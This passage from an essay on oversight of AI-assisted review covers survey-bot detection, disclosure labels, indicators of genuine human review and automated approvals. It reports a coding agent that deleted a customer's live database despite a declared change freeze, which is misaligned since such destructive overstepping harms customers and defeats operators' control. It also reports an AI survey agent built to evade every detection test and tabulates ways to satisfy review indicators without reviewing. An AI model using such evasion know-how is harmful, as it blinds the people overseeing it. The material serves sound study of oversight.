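Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, show how much detection depends on keeping the tests secret. They tried 12 tests for AI agents that fill in surveys, including hidden instructions like those in ICML's papers, and checked them on 211 people who answered in person. The best test measured typing speed, rhythm and keystrokes. It flagged none of these people, but it flagged every commercial agent working alone and every agent from six experts who hadn't seen the tests. Another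 expert, who knew the tests and could practise on them, built an agent that the researchers never detected.

That agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so survey cheats have little reason to use it. But a developer might gladly spend six dollars to avoid half an hour of reading. The researchers also warn that their tests may miss people who answer a survey themselves with some help from a model, and many people who delegate reviews probably work in a similar way. A company would do better to use logs to choose which approvals to ask about than to turn the logs into a score.

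Disclosure labels only work if people fill them in honestly. A useful label gives the model and version, and says whether the model made the judgement or only tidied the wording, so that the organisation can see when two approvals came from the same model. But people can easily leave labels vague. Ghanem, who wants organisations to measure independence for each pairing of author and checker, declares using generative AI for language editing and reference checking but doesn't name the model. The omission hardly matters for the language editing, but anyone who wanted an independent check of the references would need to know which model to avoid.

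Some people disclose AI use when nothing depends on it. Nine of the 155 researchers who answered the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of it. If a company gives less credit for reviews labelled as using AI, its reviewers will have a reason to stop labelling them. If it requires a label but never acts on it, many reviewers will probably tick the box by default, including those who only used AI to correct their spelling, and the label would no longer identify delegated reviews. Reviewers can admit delegation more easily when the consequence is tolerable. For example, the company could accept the labelled review as the AI's and ask somebody else for the human one.

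### Testing an indicator of real review

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes indicators meant to show when oversight has failed. The table lists four, each with a way to satisfy it without doing the oversight.

| Indicator | What it can show | How to satisfy it without real review |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted faults, without AI | Whether the person is able to review | Do well in the test, then approve everyday work unread |
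| Median review time compared with the time available | Whether a proper reading was possible | Leave the page open |
| Disagreement between the person's first verdict and the AI's | Whether the person has an independent view | Disagree at random |
| Overrides compared with the AI's measured error rate | Whether the person corrects the AI | Override at random |

Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. Suppose the AI's recommendations are wrong 2% of the time and a careful reviewer catches 70% of those errors, and so has reason to override 1.4% of recommendations. After 50 decisions, there is a 49% chance that this reviewer has not overridden anything. That chance falls below 5% only after 213 decisions. An employer who applied the rule after a week or two could easily accuse a careful reviewer of not reviewing.

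Even after 213 decisions, a reviewer who overrode 1.4% of recommendations at random would look just as careful as one who overrode the same share after checking them. To tell the two apart, the employer has to know which recommendations were wrong, which is easiest if it planted the faults itself.

Comparing a reviewer's results in supervised sessions without AI with their results in everyday work can show more than either alone. If a reviewer catches 35% of planted faults in a supervised session but 85% of similar faults in everyday work, a model is probably responsible for much of the difference. This doesn't prove that the reviewer has delegated the review, since they may still be checking the model's findings carefully, but the company now knows that it depends heavily on a model and can test that model directly.

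### Approving without a person

If the model turns out to catch nearly all the errors found in review, the company can drop the human signature and record the approval as an automated check. The record could state the model and version, its catch rate and false-rejection rate on test cases, the date of the test, and who authorised its use. Anyone relying on the approval could then estimate how much more likely the check is to approve sound work than faulty work, which they can't do from a colleague's name.

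Ghanem would allow full automation where an action is quick to undo, would do little harm if wrong, gives attackers little opportunity to influence it, and is checked independently of the AI taking it. As evidence of what such systems can do, Ghanem cites a 2025 contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency. Working without human help, the finalists' systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. They also found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%), while few companies could say what share their human reviewers catch.

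Even when dropping the human sign-off lets no extra faults through, reviewers stop learning the code, and authors no longer expect a colleague to see it. A team that values these benefits of review could keep some human reviews to preserve them, without counting those reviews as a safety check.

The main objection is that somebody has to answer for the decision, and a model can't. Ghanem agrees, but argues that a person need not approve each action. A named owner would be responsible for what the system is supposed to do, the limits on its actions and the remaining risk, and would have the power to stop it. Ghanem's example is a coding platform whose agent deleted a customer's live database in 2025 despite a declared freeze on changes. The chief executive answered for it publicly, and the company added technical safeguards, including automatic separation of development work from live data.

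An owner who answers for thousands of approvals could become a moral crumple zone too. To avoid that, the owner needs to know the measured error rates and have the authority to withdraw the check from work it handles badly. Where the law requires meaningful human involvement, as the GDPR does for some automated decisions, somebody still has to consider the individual case, even if the check has a named owner. The owner also has to repeat the tests after every model update, or the record will describe a check that the organisation no longer uses.
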